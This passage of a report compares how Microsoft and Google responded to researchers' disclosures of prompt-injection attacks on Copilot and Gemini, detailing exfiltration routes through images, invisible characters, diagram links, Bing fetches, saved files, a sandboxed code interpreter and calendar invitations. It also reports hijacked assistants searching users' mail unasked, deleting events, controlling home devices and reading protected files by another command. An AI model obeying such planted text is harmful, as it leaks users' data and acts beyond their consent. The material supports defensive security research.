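Bing Chat, which later became Copilot, could read the web page a user was visiting. Johann Rehberger showed that a comment or an advertisement on the page could make Bing Chat leak other text from the same page through a Markdown image. In his video, Bing Chat started following the malicious text immediately but waited two conversation turns before including the image, which made it harder for a user to connect the image to the malicious text.

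Rehberger reported the flaw on April 8, 2023, one day before reporting the same weakness to OpenAI. Microsoft was generally blocking outside images in May. According to Embrace The Red, Microsoft gave notice on June 15 that the fix was complete. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger credits Microsoft with being the first vendor to acknowledge and address the problem.

Bing Chat still had to display the pictures it created, so Microsoft's new browser rule allowed images from four Bing addresses, including the search engine's address, www.bing.com. Three years later, researchers used a search feature at that address to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

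Microsoft repaired Azure AI Playground differently. As far as Rehberger could tell, Microsoft inserted a space into the Markdown for an image so that the site no longer recognized it as an image, according to Embrace The Red. Because both products had the same flaw, the different repairs suggest that each team wrote its own.

### Invisible characters in a link

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a set of characters that mirror ordinary letters but don't appear on screen. Copilot could write stolen text in these characters and attach it to a link. Dana would see an address that looked harmless, but clicking it would send her meeting code to the stranger.

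On January 17, 2024, Rehberger reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot was vulnerable to this technique. MSRC closed the report the next day as low severity. Rehberger replied that the severity would not be low if the technique were part of a longer attack, but received no response, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*.

Rehberger then built the longer attack. A malicious email or shared document made Copilot search for more of the user's mail and files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks* points out that Copilot did this without the user's consent. Copilot then hid what it found in a link. On February 10, Rehberger sent Microsoft a demonstration that stole sales figures, and Microsoft opened an internal case three days later. In March, Rehberger added a second demonstration that stole login codes for the messaging service Slack.

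Microsoft's rules partly justify the first decision. Invisible characters can't steal data by themselves, and Microsoft requires a specific security impact to count a prompt injection as a vulnerability. But when MSRC closed the report, it had a warning from someone who had already found a real leak in Bing Chat, and it could have kept the case open and asked for a full demonstration. Microsoft closed the first report in a day but worked for months on a fix for the second. Rehberger's timeline doesn't include a severity rating for the second case, so this is the only known change in Microsoft's response.

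Rehberger dropped a plan to present the attack in April because Microsoft wanted until the end of May. In mid-May MSRC was still working on what it called a comprehensive fix. The attack had stopped working by July 2, at most 143 days after the full report. Copilot's answers apparently no longer contained links, but Microsoft didn't respond when Rehberger asked it to share details of the fix with the rest of the industry.

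Rehberger had recommended removing the invisible characters and, ideally, all clickable links. He also recommended that Copilot not search for further data automatically, because a stranger's text could trigger the search. That would have reduced what an attacker could steal, whatever route they used. Attackers were still making Copilot search the victim's mail in 2025 and 2026, so Microsoft either rejected this advice or did not apply it widely enough.

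### A login button inside a diagram

In 2025 Adam Logue found that Copilot could still display a working link if the link was part of a diagram. He hid instructions in an Excel file that made Copilot fetch recent emails, encode them, and draw a diagram with a fake login button in Mermaid, a notation that turns text into charts. The button's address contained the emails, so clicking it sent them to the attacker, according to a summary on the developer site daily.dev.

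Logue noticed a similarity to an earlier attack on the code editor Cursor. Red Hot Cyber explains that a Mermaid diagram in Cursor could load remote images, so an attacker could steal data without the user clicking anything. Logue also drew on TaskTracker, Microsoft's own research into detecting when a model drifts from the user's task, to write the hidden text.

After talking to MSRC staff at the DEF CON hacking conference, Logue sent the complete report on August 15, 2025. Microsoft had trouble reproducing the attack at first, and Logue supplied videos. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* reports that MSRC confirmed the flaw on September 8 and resolved it by September 26. Microsoft removed the links and other interactive content from Copilot's diagrams.

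Logue received no bounty because Microsoft 365 Copilot was out of scope under the bounty rules at the time, though Microsoft did not dispute that the flaw was real. Those rules gave researchers little financial reason to test an assistant that could read company email.

A few weeks later, on October 16, 2025, Rehberger reported another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and this time Microsoft awarded a bounty, on December 17. Rehberger doesn't name the program that paid. Microsoft's "In Scope by Default" policy may explain the different outcome, since it covers products without their own bounty program.

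### A preview that loaded fonts

Rehberger's new leak used a feature that displayed small web pages inside Copilot's answers. Microsoft removed ordinary images from these pages, but a web page can also request a background picture or a font from another server, and the requested address can carry stolen data just as an ordinary image's can.

Copilot normally showed the page's code first, and the user had to click to see the preview. But hidden instructions could get Copilot to open the preview itself, so the attack didn't need that click. In one demonstration, a user opened a malicious Word document and typed "hi there". Copilot found an email about a code and sent the email's contents to Rehberger's server.

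The browser's list of approved servers should have prevented this. Rehberger found that the list varied with the site Copilot was running on, such as Word Online or SharePoint, and was looser for fonts than for images. It also included test environments, addresses under a domain where outside customers could host files, and entries with what looked like employees' user names. Embrace The Red concludes that nobody was controlling these lists tightly.

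Microsoft resolved the leak on March 5, 2026, 140 days after the first report, and assigned it CVE-2026-24299. Rehberger's reports also covered false memories, which a later section discusses.

### Reprompt

A link to Copilot can contain a question that is submitted when someone opens the link. The security company Varonis used this in an attack it called Reprompt, which affected Copilot Personal, the consumer product. When the victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link, Copilot followed the instructions in it.

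Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the attack took the user's name, location and details of events from earlier chats, and kept running after the user closed the chat. The link the user clicked contained only the first instruction. Copilot received the rest from the attacker's server, so a security tool could not tell from the link what the attacker would steal, according to a Varonis account republished by the Cloud Security Alliance.

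Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Like Samoilenko's copy-and-paste attack, Reprompt is hard to classify because a stranger wrote the instructions but Copilot received them as the user's own question. A defense that marks outside text as untrusted would not have marked these instructions.

### SearchLeak and its Critical rating

Varonis then found that the same kind of link worked in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, meetings and files. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes two further flaws that let an attacker extract the results.

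Suppose Dana clicked such a link. Copilot searched her mailbox for the meeting code and began an answer containing an image whose address included the code, TULIP-7. Microsoft's software was supposed to mark the answer as plain text so that the browser wouldn't load anything in it, but it did this only after the model had finished writing. By then, Dana's browser had already requested the image, because it displayed the answer as it arrived.

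The browser still blocked requests to unknown servers, but its list allowed every address under bing.com. Bing has a feature that fetches and analyzes a picture from a given address. Dana's browser contacted Bing, and Bing contacted the stranger's server at an address that contained her code.

Taler points out that both of these flaws are of long-known types and that only the instructions in the link were specific to AI. Taler advises companies to treat any approved domain that fetches addresses on request as a possible route for data theft. EchoLeak had used a Teams service of this kind the year before. If Microsoft had searched its approved domains for other such services after EchoLeak, it would probably have found Bing's.

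Microsoft assigned SearchLeak the identifier CVE-2026-42824 on June 4, 2026, and fixed the flaw on its own servers. It rated the flaw Critical, although its AI bug bar rates data theft that needs a click as Important. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* includes no explanation from Microsoft for the rating and reports a CVSS score of only 6.5.

There are a few plausible reasons. MSRC treats the bug bar as guidance and may have given more weight to the range of company data an attacker could reach. It may also have used Microsoft's separate severity classification for online services, since two of the three flaws in SearchLeak were conventional web flaws and the bounty rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot cite that classification beside the AI one. Or someone may have applied the label inconsistently. The choice matters because Microsoft's highest standard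 award is twice as large for a Critical flaw as for an Important one.

Varonis disclosed another Copilot attack, CoSnitch, in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. It involved planted memories, which this report discusses later.

### ReLeak

The team that found EchoLeak now works at Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in September 2025. On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Like EchoLeak, each began with an unopened email that Copilot retrieved when the victim asked an ordinary work question.

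**Images through Bing (CVE-2026-124115).** Copilot put confidential data in the address of an image, the browser loaded the image, and Bing passed the data to an outside server. Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that SearchLeak used a similar channel but needed at least one click. Cato began reporting its findings less than two months after Microsoft assigned a CVE to SearchLeak. Microsoft had therefore repaired SearchLeak without stopping Bing from passing data to outside servers.

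**Generated files (CVE-2026-124132).** Copilot can save its work as a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file. Cato made it save a file containing a link that carried private data. Microsoft's servers processed the file in the background and requested the link. In Cato's tests, this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, whether or not anyone opened the file. A filter that checks only what Copilot displays in the chat would have missed the link.

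Copilot's code interpreter runs programs in a sandbox, a closed environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, allows no network traffic in or out. Cato got around this restriction and had a program send the data directly to an outside server (CVE-2026-78501). Microsoft rated the flaw Critical, and its severity score (CVSS) rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. Agents that customers build with Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, but Antipov reports no confirmation that the flaw affected them.

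Microsoft received the reports between July 29 and August 20. It fixed the code interpreter on September 17, the generated files on November 11 and the Bing route on November 15, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarizes reporting by BleepingComputer, gives the same dates. Customers did not need to install anything.

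The interpreter may have been the easiest to fix because Microsoft only had to restore a restriction it had already promised. Bing's image fetching and the background processing of files presumably serve other purposes, so Microsoft could not just turn them off.

Cato said it knew of no attacks on real customers. Microsoft could check this more thoroughly, since the data passed through its own servers in all three cases. Faisal reports that when Cato published, two of the three CVE numbers were still marked "reserved" and had no full public entries.

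Cato's researchers found the flaws using AI agents that wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Rehberger had done something similar on a smaller scale by asking Copilot to list as many ways as it could to load an outside file. If attackers can search for ways to get data out with so little effort, blocking them one at a time becomes less effective.

### What Microsoft says its defenses do

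In July 2025, a month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft published an account of how it defends its products at three stages.

The first stage is meant to keep the model from following instructions in outside text. Microsoft gives the model standing instructions and uses a technique called Spotlighting, which changes outside text so that the model can recognize it. Spotlighting can put random markers around the text, insert a special character between all the words, or convert the whole text into a code that the model can read. Under the standing instructions, the model must not obey anything marked in this way. Microsoft classes both methods as probabilistic.

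At the second stage, a classifier called Prompt Shields looks for known kinds of injection in several languages. Microsoft has since added a filter that screens emails before they reach its assistants. In early July 2026, its email security service began quarantining messages it identified with high confidence as containing prompt injections, according to a notice from Microsoft (2026). The filter was on by default, but only for customers with certain subscriptions.

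The last stage limits the damage. Companies can restrict which files Copilot may use, Microsoft blocks known ways of sending stolen data out, and some actions need the user's approval. Microsoft compares these measures to protections that stop attackers from exploiting memory errors that programmers failed to remove. It says it designs its systems so that a successful injection will not harm customers.

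Microsoft failed to meet that demanding standard three times in ReLeak. The injections got past its protections, and data could still leak out. Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

### The cause or one exit at a time?

Cato, which sells AI security products, blames Copilot's inability to reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions. Cato is right, but no vendor has solved this problem, so it is a poor measure of Microsoft's progress. Rehberger, also a frequent critic, thinks vendors can realistically enforce rules only on the routes by which data leaves the system. Blocking those routes is therefore a reasonable strategy, and Microsoft should be judged on whether it blocks a whole type of route or only the reported example.

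The table shows the routes that researchers used. The times for ReLeak are ranges because the exact date of each report is not public.

| Report | How the data left | Click needed? | Report to fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing Chat (2023) | Image | No | 68 days |
| Invisible characters (2024) | Link | Yes | At most 143 days from the full report |
| Mermaid (2025) | Link in a diagram | Yes | 42 days |
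| Reprompt (2025–26) | Requests to the attacker's server | Yes | About 5 months |
| Web page preview (2025–26) | Font | No | 140 days |
| SearchLeak (2026) | Image fetched by Bing | Yes | Unknown |
| ReLeak (2026) | Program in the code interpreter | No | 28 to 50 days |
| ReLeak (2026) | Link in a saved file | No | 83 to 105 days |
| ReLeak (2026) | Image fetched by Bing | No | 87 to 109 days |

The best evidence for Cato's view is that two attacks used Bing in one year. Microsoft said in 2025 that it responds to every report by looking for variants, and these two attacks are very close variants. In one, Bing fetched an image after a click, and in the other it fetched an image without a click. The attacks may have used different Bing features, but a search for variants should have covered both.

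Microsoft could not have stopped data from leaving through the web page preview, the saved files or the code interpreter in 2023, because they relied on abilities Copilot didn't have yet. But it could have required every new feature to pass the same check before contacting an outside server. The cases involving fonts and saved files suggest that Microsoft had no such check, or that the check didn't cover them.

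OpenAI's exact-address rule for ChatGPT is closer to a general fix. In the spring of 2026, Rehberger did not think Copilot used anything similar. The rule would have stopped both Bing attacks, because the address containing Dana's code would not have been in any index. It could also have stopped the saved-file leak if Microsoft's background servers had applied it. It would not have helped with the code interpreter, where the sandbox had to block the traffic.

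Microsoft has made some progress, since an attacker in SearchLeak needed three flaws and a click to do what a single image could do in Bing Chat. But ReLeak again required no click, and Microsoft's later fixes were not consistently faster than its first.

### When there is no exit to block

Håkon Måløy reported in 2026 that hidden text in a source document could make Copilot in Word alter the figures in a new report. Copilot could also copy the hidden text into that report, which could then affect the next document someone made from it. Because the attack does its damage inside a company's own files, blocking outside addresses doesn't help, and Microsoft has to rely on changing the model's behavior.

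Måløy reported this on March 6. Microsoft confirmed the behavior and released a first mitigation on April 3. The mitigation stopped the original wording of the attack, but Måløy got the same behavior with a different task on April 9. On July 14, Microsoft tried again by upgrading the underlying model to GPT-5.5. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026) explains that Måløy reproduced the attack the next day on the newer GPT-5.6. After two extensions, Måløy published on July 28, 144 days after the initial report, but withheld the text of the attack because it still worked. Constantin's *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (2026) also reported that neither fix had closed the underlying flaw.

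Microsoft did more about the report than its bug bar requires. The table gives no severity for an attack that only manipulates output, yet Microsoft opened two cases and worked with Måløy for months. It had no reliable fix, which helps explain why, when an attack sends data out, Microsoft prefers to block the route the data takes.

Microsoft has also researched a more general defense called information-flow control, in which software tracks which text came from outside and limits what that text can influence, however the model interprets it. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends this to companies that build their own assistants, and advises them to assume that some injections will succeed. It warns that layered defenses of this kind add complexity, can slow a product down, and in some cases block legitimate work. In July 2025 Microsoft listed its own version,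 FIDES, under research and did not say that Copilot used it.

For Dana, a strict version could stop Copilot from both using her other mail and contacting an outside server in the same conversation once it had read the stranger's newsletter. That would protect TULIP-7 from all three ReLeak attacks. It might also stop Copilot from looking something up on the web for her after summarizing her inbox, which is one reason people connect an assistant to both.

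## Which Gemini reports did Google fix, and which did it close as intended behavior?

Google has usually fixed Gemini flaws that let an attacker receive private data. It closed two prominent reports in which hidden text changed only what Gemini told the user. However, it paid for one report that had demonstrated only a phishing link, and it declined to fix a leak that needed one click. It labeled a report of data theft in its coding tool Antigravity "intended behavior" while saying it was working on fixes.

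### Attacks that changed only Gemini's answers

In 2024 Google was adding Gemini to the sidebars of Gmail, Slides and Drive in its Workspace office suite. *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation* (Martin and Yeung, 2024), published by the security company HiddenLayer, describes attacks on Gemini in all three. In Gmail, Martin and Yeung hid instructions in an email by writing them in white text. When the user asked about the email, Gemini warned that the user's password had been compromised and gave a fake Google address for changing it.

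In Slides, they put the instructions in the speaker notes. Gemini summarized a presentation as soon as the user opened the sidebar, so the attack worked without the user asking anything. Gemini wrote a joke poem instead of a summary. In Drive, an instruction in one document changed Gemini's summary of another, and the instruction could also come from a file shared by a different account.

None of these demonstrations sent data to anyone. Google declined to track the Gmail report as a security issue and marked it "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". Google said it already knew about the Slides problem and gave it the same classification. SecurityWeek's *Security Firm Shows How Threat Actors Could Abuse Google’s Gemini AI Assistant* also reported that Google planned no fixes. The label makes more sense if it refers to Gemini using whatever text a document contains, since Google presumably didn't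 intend Gemini to issue fake password warnings.

On September 18, 2025, the security company FireTail reported that Gemini followed instructions written in invisible characters, the same kind that Johann Rehberger had used against Copilot. vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* describes a calendar invitation with the visible title "Meeting", which Gemini read as "Meeting. It is optional." The hidden text could also replace the description, the meeting link and the organizer's name. In one test, it named Barack Obama as the sender. The attack worked even if the victim didn't accept the invitation.

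An attacker could use this to get Dana to join a call she thought her manager had arranged. FireTail also warned that hidden commands could make an assistant search an inbox and send out what it found, but its calendar demonstration changed only Gemini's answer.

Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that acting on it "would not make our users less prone to such attacks", according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. Social engineering means tricking a person instead of breaking into a system. FireTail published its findings after Google gave what Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* calls a "no action" response.

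Unlike most injections, this one has a simple partial defense, because software can delete the characters before the model reads them. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack by cleaning their input. Rehberger first reported the weakness to Google when Gemini was still called Bard, and in November 2025 he wrote that Google still hadn't addressed it in the model or the API. FireTail's *Peek a Boo 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini was vulnerable to a related trick that hides text behind an emoji, while ChatGPT and Claude were not.

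0DIN, a Mozilla program that rewards people for finding flaws in AI models, published a third attack of this type on July 10, 2025. An email contained a hidden instruction for Gemini to add a fake security alert to its summary, saying that the user's Gmail password had been compromised and giving a phone number to call. As with HiddenLayer's attack on Gmail, the attacker gained nothing unless the user believed the warning. 0DIN's *Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) rates the flaw medium and gives its disclosure date as February 4, five months before publication.

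It is unclear whether Google fixed the flaw in this report or declined to fix it. Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* points to a general account of Gemini's defenses that Google published in June, but neither the article nor 0DIN quotes a reply from Google about this attack.

### Google's published defenses

In its June account, Google (2025) described several layers of protection. Gemini replaces links it considers unsafe with the words "suspicious link removed". It asks users to confirm some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event, and can tell them about attacks it has stopped. Google also said that Gemini would not display images from external URLs, so EchoLeak's image attack did not apply to it.

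Google explains on a Workspace help page that Gemini may warn the user about malicious content, omit that content from its answer or decline to answer. Google was therefore trying to block the kind of email that it had classed as intended behavior in 2024, even though it had declined to track HiddenLayer's report as a bug. Google released these defenses before 0DIN's report was publicized, so the publicity can't explain them.

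Blocking outside images is a deterministic defense, so it should protect Dana's meeting code from the image attack. Most of the other defenses require Google to recognize something as dangerous, which makes a link containing the code harder to stop. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* points out that Google checks links against Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites, which won't yet list a site an attacker has just set up. If the newsletter only makes Gemini give Dana the wrong meeting time, there is no link to check, so Google has to detect the instruction in the newsletter.

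### Leaks through images

Google had been fixing image leaks since 2023. Rehberger reported one on August 30, 2023, in Vertex AI's Generative AI Studio, a site where developers try out Google's models. The leak worked only if the user pasted in the attacker's text. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* reports that Google considered the impact high and the likelihood low, and fixed the leak.

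The Bard leak was more serious because Bard could read the user's email and documents. Rehberger reported it on September 19, 2023, and when he asked for an update on October 19, Google confirmed that it had fixed the flaw. Embrace The Red found that Bard still displayed images and that Google hadn't changed its browser rule, which still trusted the domain Rehberger had used to collect the data. Google seemed to have added a filter to keep data out of image addresses, but it didn't explain the fix.

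In November 2023 Rehberger found the same flaw in the assistant for Colab, Google's online tool for writing and running code. The developers had told the model not to display images, but Rehberger got around that instruction. At first an attacker could reach the assistant only through text the user pasted in. Rehberger warned Google that the flaw would become severe if Colab began giving the model the contents of users' notebooks. According to Embrace The Red's *Google Colab AI* (2024), Google fixed the flaw without paying a reward. Colab later started giving the model notebook contents, but by then an attacker could no longer use images to steal data.

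The leak appeared again in 2024 in Google AI Studio, another site for developers. Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio* reports that Google fixed it quickly and that the site had no browser rule to stop images from contacting arbitrary servers. Google seems to have handled the leak product by product, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat and Azure AI Playground.

That may also explain GeminiJack, an attack on Gemini Enterprise that Noma Security reported in 2025. Gemini Enterprise searches a company's mail, calendars and documents. An attacker could share a document containing hidden instructions and wait for an employee to ask about a related subject, such as budgets. Gemini would answer the question but also search for other confidential material and leak it through an image address.

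Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that it had mitigated GeminiJack, a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, and that Noma's description of the flaw was accurate. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* dates the report to June 2025 and the completed fix to November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* also gives June and says that Noma reported the flaw the day it found it, but SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* gives May.

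If the June date is right, Noma reported an image leak in Gemini Enterprise the same month Google published its assurance about EchoLeak. The assurance may have been true of the Gemini app, but Gemini Enterprise evidently lacked an effective version of that defense.

Noma wrote that Google's fix addressed the underlying confusion between instructions and content, which would be a much bigger achievement than blocking an image. There is little reason to assume Google managed this, because no other vendor has, and Noma's Sasi Levi told SC Media that Google hadn't disclosed the technical details.

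### Leaks and phishing through links

Google has been less consistent about links. After the Colab fix, Rehberger could still get the assistant to print a link that carried data. Colab showed a confirmation page before opening outside links, but not for links to Google's own domains, which included the one Rehberger had used to collect data from Bard. In the demonstration, one click sent the user's name, email address and source code to an attacker's log.

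Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes three flaws in Gemini that the company reported between December 2024 and April 2025. Two of the demonstrations used links. The first attacked Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps Google's cloud customers understand their system logs. When a browser visits a website, it sends a short text identifying itself, which the site usually logs. An attacker could send instructions instead. When an employee asked Gemini about the log entry, Gemini included a phishing link in its summary.

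Tenable demonstrated only the phishing, but thought an attacker could also have Gemini look up a company's cloud resources and put the results in a link. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) dates the report to December 19, 2024, the bounty to February 6, 2025, and the fix to March 5, 76 days after the report. Google stopped showing clickable links in log summaries.

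In the second attack, a malicious website added searches to a visitor's Google history, which a version of Gemini read to personalize its answers. The searches included instructions to print a link containing the visitor's location and saved information. When the visitor clicked the link, the data went to the attacker.

Google received this report on April 4, 2025, classified the flaw as an abuse risk the next day and paid a bounty on April 10. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025) shows that on July 10 Google was still working on mitigations and asked for a further delay. Google had rolled back the vulnerable model by the time Tenable published its advisory on July 25, 112 days after the report.

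On October 5, 2025, Checkmarx reported that hidden text could make Gemini print a link containing private data. Google closed the report four days later as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". It replied that the risk wasn't severe enough to track as a security bug, and that its reward program covered only flaws that "substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data". Checkmarx found the refusal acceptable but thought users should be warned, since Google was leaving them to manage the risk.

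The status and the reply give different reasons: that Google can't fix the problem, and that it isn't serious enough. The first reason helps explain why Tenable had more success with a similar leak. Google could roll back a model that relied too heavily on search history and remove links from log summaries without losing much. But the main Gemini app would be far less useful if it couldn't link to the pages it found.

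### Leaks and actions through Gemini's tools

The third flaw Tenable found let it leak a user's saved information without images or links. Tenable got Gemini to open a web page whose address contained that information. Radware found the same weakness in ChatGPT's Deep Research that summer. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* dates the report to April 16, 2025, the bounty to June 12 and the fix to June 18, 63 days after the report. Google says only that it now prevents such leaks when the instruction comes from an indirect prompt injection.

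On February 22, 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair sent Google a report on what became 14 attacks against Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They hid instructions in text such as the title of a calendar invitation, which Gemini read when the user asked about upcoming events. The instructions often told Gemini to wait until the user typed an ordinary word such as "thanks". Gemini then opened the windows in an apartment, turned on a boiler, deleted calendar events or started streaming the user's video over Zoom. Another attack sent out the subjects of the user's emails.

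Google asked for 90 days and described its response as a "focused, high-priority effort". It extended user confirmations to more actions, improved its checks on links and added a classifier to detect malicious instructions. It also reran the original attacks with many variations, and says it deployed the defenses to all users before the researchers published. Nassi and colleagues rated 73 percent of the threats they analyzed as high or critical risks and estimated that the mitigations could lower the risk to between very low and medium. These ratings come from their own framework, not from measured success rates.

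Google's statement calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had carried out the attacks on working products. Some of the attacks only made Gemini insult the user or promote a website. If Nassi and colleagues had reported only those, Google might have closed the report as it did HiddenLayer's. But they reported them together with others, including one that opened the windows in someone's home, and Google applied the same general defenses to all of them.

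In January 2026 the security company Miggo published another calendar attack. When the user asked Gemini a question such as "Am I free on Saturday?", instructions in a stranger's invitation made it summarize the user's private meetings, paste the summary into a new calendar event and tell the user the time was free. The attacker could read the new event, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*. The data never left Google's servers, so blocking images and outside links could not have prevented the leak.

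Google confirmed the vulnerability and added protections. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) reports that, according to Miggo's Liad Eliyahu, the attack had worked despite the changes Google made after the 2025 invitation attacks. Google had said that Gemini would ask users to approve risky operations on their Workspace data. Either creating an event didn't count as risky, or Miggo found a way to bypass the approval request.

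### Antigravity's "known issues"

Google released Antigravity, a code editor in which AI agents write and run programs, on November 18, 2025. Because the agents can run programs, a successful injection may expose the files on a developer's computer. Within about a week, several researchers had shown that Antigravity could leak those files.

One of them, P1njc70r, reported that attackers could use hidden text to steal data through Markdown images, and said that Google had flagged the report as intended behavior. Willison (2025) also points out in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* that Google listed data theft and code execution on a public page of "known issues". Google didn't reward reports of anything on the list, but it said it was working on fixes, so "intended behavior" didn't mean that Google wanted to keep the behavior.

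Some of these flaws were older than Antigravity. Google had based the product on Windsurf, a coding tool whose code it licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion, and Rehberger had reported the same weaknesses to Windsurf in May 2025. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* suggests that the launch caught Google's security team off guard. This is a guess, but it is consistent with Google shipping known flaws and starting to document them publicly after researchers reported them.

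PromptArmor didn't report another attack to Google because Google had already acknowledged such risks on its known-issues page. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* shows how tiny hidden text on a web page made Gemini collect a developer's passwords for a cloud service and send them to an attacker. Antigravity's default settings should have stopped Gemini from reading the file containing the passwords, but Gemini used another command to read it. The default list of approved sites also included one where anyone can record incoming requests. Google warned new users about data theft during setup, but PromptArmor considered the warning inadequate because Antigravity encourages people to leave several agents running unwatched.

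Google also cited the list when it closed a report that the list arguably didn't cover. On November 19, the security company Mindgard reported that a malicious project could plant a command that would run every time Antigravity started, even after the user reinstalled it. Google closed the report on November 21 as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and referred Mindgard to the page. But in the page's entry on code execution, Google invited reports of attacks that worked with automatic commands turned off, as Mindgard's did. Mindgard replied that its flaw wasn't listed, and Google reopened the case the same day.

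On November 25, Mindgard noticed that Google had broadened the entry on data theft from leaks through Markdown to "multiple vectors", including tool calls. Mindgard argued that even the new wording didn't describe the flaw it had reported, and complained that Google hadn't told it about the change. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) came out that day. Google then told Mindgard that it had filed a bug with the product team, though its first impression was that the flaw didn't deserve a reward.

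Google reopened the report in response to the appeal, four days before Mindgard published. Publicity may have sped up the next step. Of the Gemini cases, this one comes closest to a reversal after publicity.

Google later fixed other flaws in Antigravity. *The Space Race* (Magid and Kupchik, 2026) reports that Google fixed three issues found by Lumia Security and left two alone because it didn't think they crossed a security boundary. In April 2026, CyberScoop reported that Google had patched a flaw found by Pillar Security, which let an attacker run code by combining prompt injection with Antigravity's ability to create files. These fixes show that Google was willing to treat some injections in Antigravity as vulnerabilities, but they don't establish whether it fixed the image and web-page leaks on its original list.

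Microsoft has also applied a looser standard to a coding assistant. Checkmarx reported in October 2025 that Copilot Chat could leak a developer's secret key through an image. Microsoft decided on November 4 that this was not a vulnerability, partly because it assumes developers review and trust the code they choose to run. It also said the attack needed several unusual user actions and didn't work reliably.

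### How well the pattern holds

The table lists the main cases by what the researchers demonstrated.

| Report | What happened | Google's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vertex AI, Bard and Colab images (2023) | Data left without a click | Fixed |
| AI Studio images (2024) | Data left without a click | Fixed |
| Gemini browsing tool (2025) | Data left without a click | Fixed in 63 days |
| GeminiJack (2025) | Data left without a click | Fixed in about 5 months |
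| Miggo's calendar attack (2026) | Data reached the attacker without a click | Fixed |
| Nassi and colleagues' invitations (2025) | Data left, Gemini took actions and answers changed | Mitigated before publication |
| Search personalization (2025) | Data left after a click | Model rolled back |
| Checkmarx's link (2025) | Data left after a click | Closed as infeasible to fix |
| Cloud Assist (2024–25) | Gemini showed a phishing link | Fixed in 76 days |
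| HiddenLayer (2024) | Only the answers changed | Closed as intended behavior |
| FireTail (2025) | Only the answers changed | Closed as social engineering |
| Antigravity images (2025) | Data left without a click | Labeled intended behavior, with fixes promised |

Outside Antigravity, Google fixed every leak in the table that needed no click. It acted on one of the two leaks that needed a click and on one of the three reports that showed only a misleading answer.

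Which reports Google fixed depended partly on how easily it could remove the cause. It could stop displaying images or roll back a model, but it had no comparable way to stop ordinary language in an email from influencing a summary. This doesn't explain FireTail's case, where Google could have deleted the invisible characters, as other companies apparently did.

The comparison with Cloud Assist is awkward for Google because both attacks could show a user a malicious link. Google may have seen more potential harm in Cloud Assist. Someone without an account could write to a company's logs, and Gemini could access information about the company's cloud systems. Tenable had explained how an attacker might combine the two. FireTail had also warned of data theft, but Google addressed only the deception in its reply. The most recent of these cases dates from April 2026, so Google may have changed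 its approach since then.

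## Do vendors treat a planted memory as a vulnerability?

The three vendors have acted most consistently when a planted memory also made an assistant leak data. OpenAI closed the first report about ChatGPT's memory as a model safety issue, and Google rated a similar attack on Gemini low in likelihood and impact. Microsoft told a researcher that it had fixed the planting of memories, but its CVE entries for the Copilot attacks describe only information theft.

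### How an assistant remembers

A language model keeps nothing between conversations, so an assistant with a memory feature has to add its saved notes about the user to the model's input each time. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) explains that ChatGPT appends these notes to its system prompt, so they can affect every response.

The model saves a memory by calling a tool. ChatGPT does this when the user asks it to remember something or when the model picks out a detail that seems important, and that detail may come from a stranger's text. Microsoft (2026) lists three ways to plant a memory: hidden text in a document, email or web page; a link that opens the assistant with a prompt already filled in; and a prompt that the user copies and pastes.

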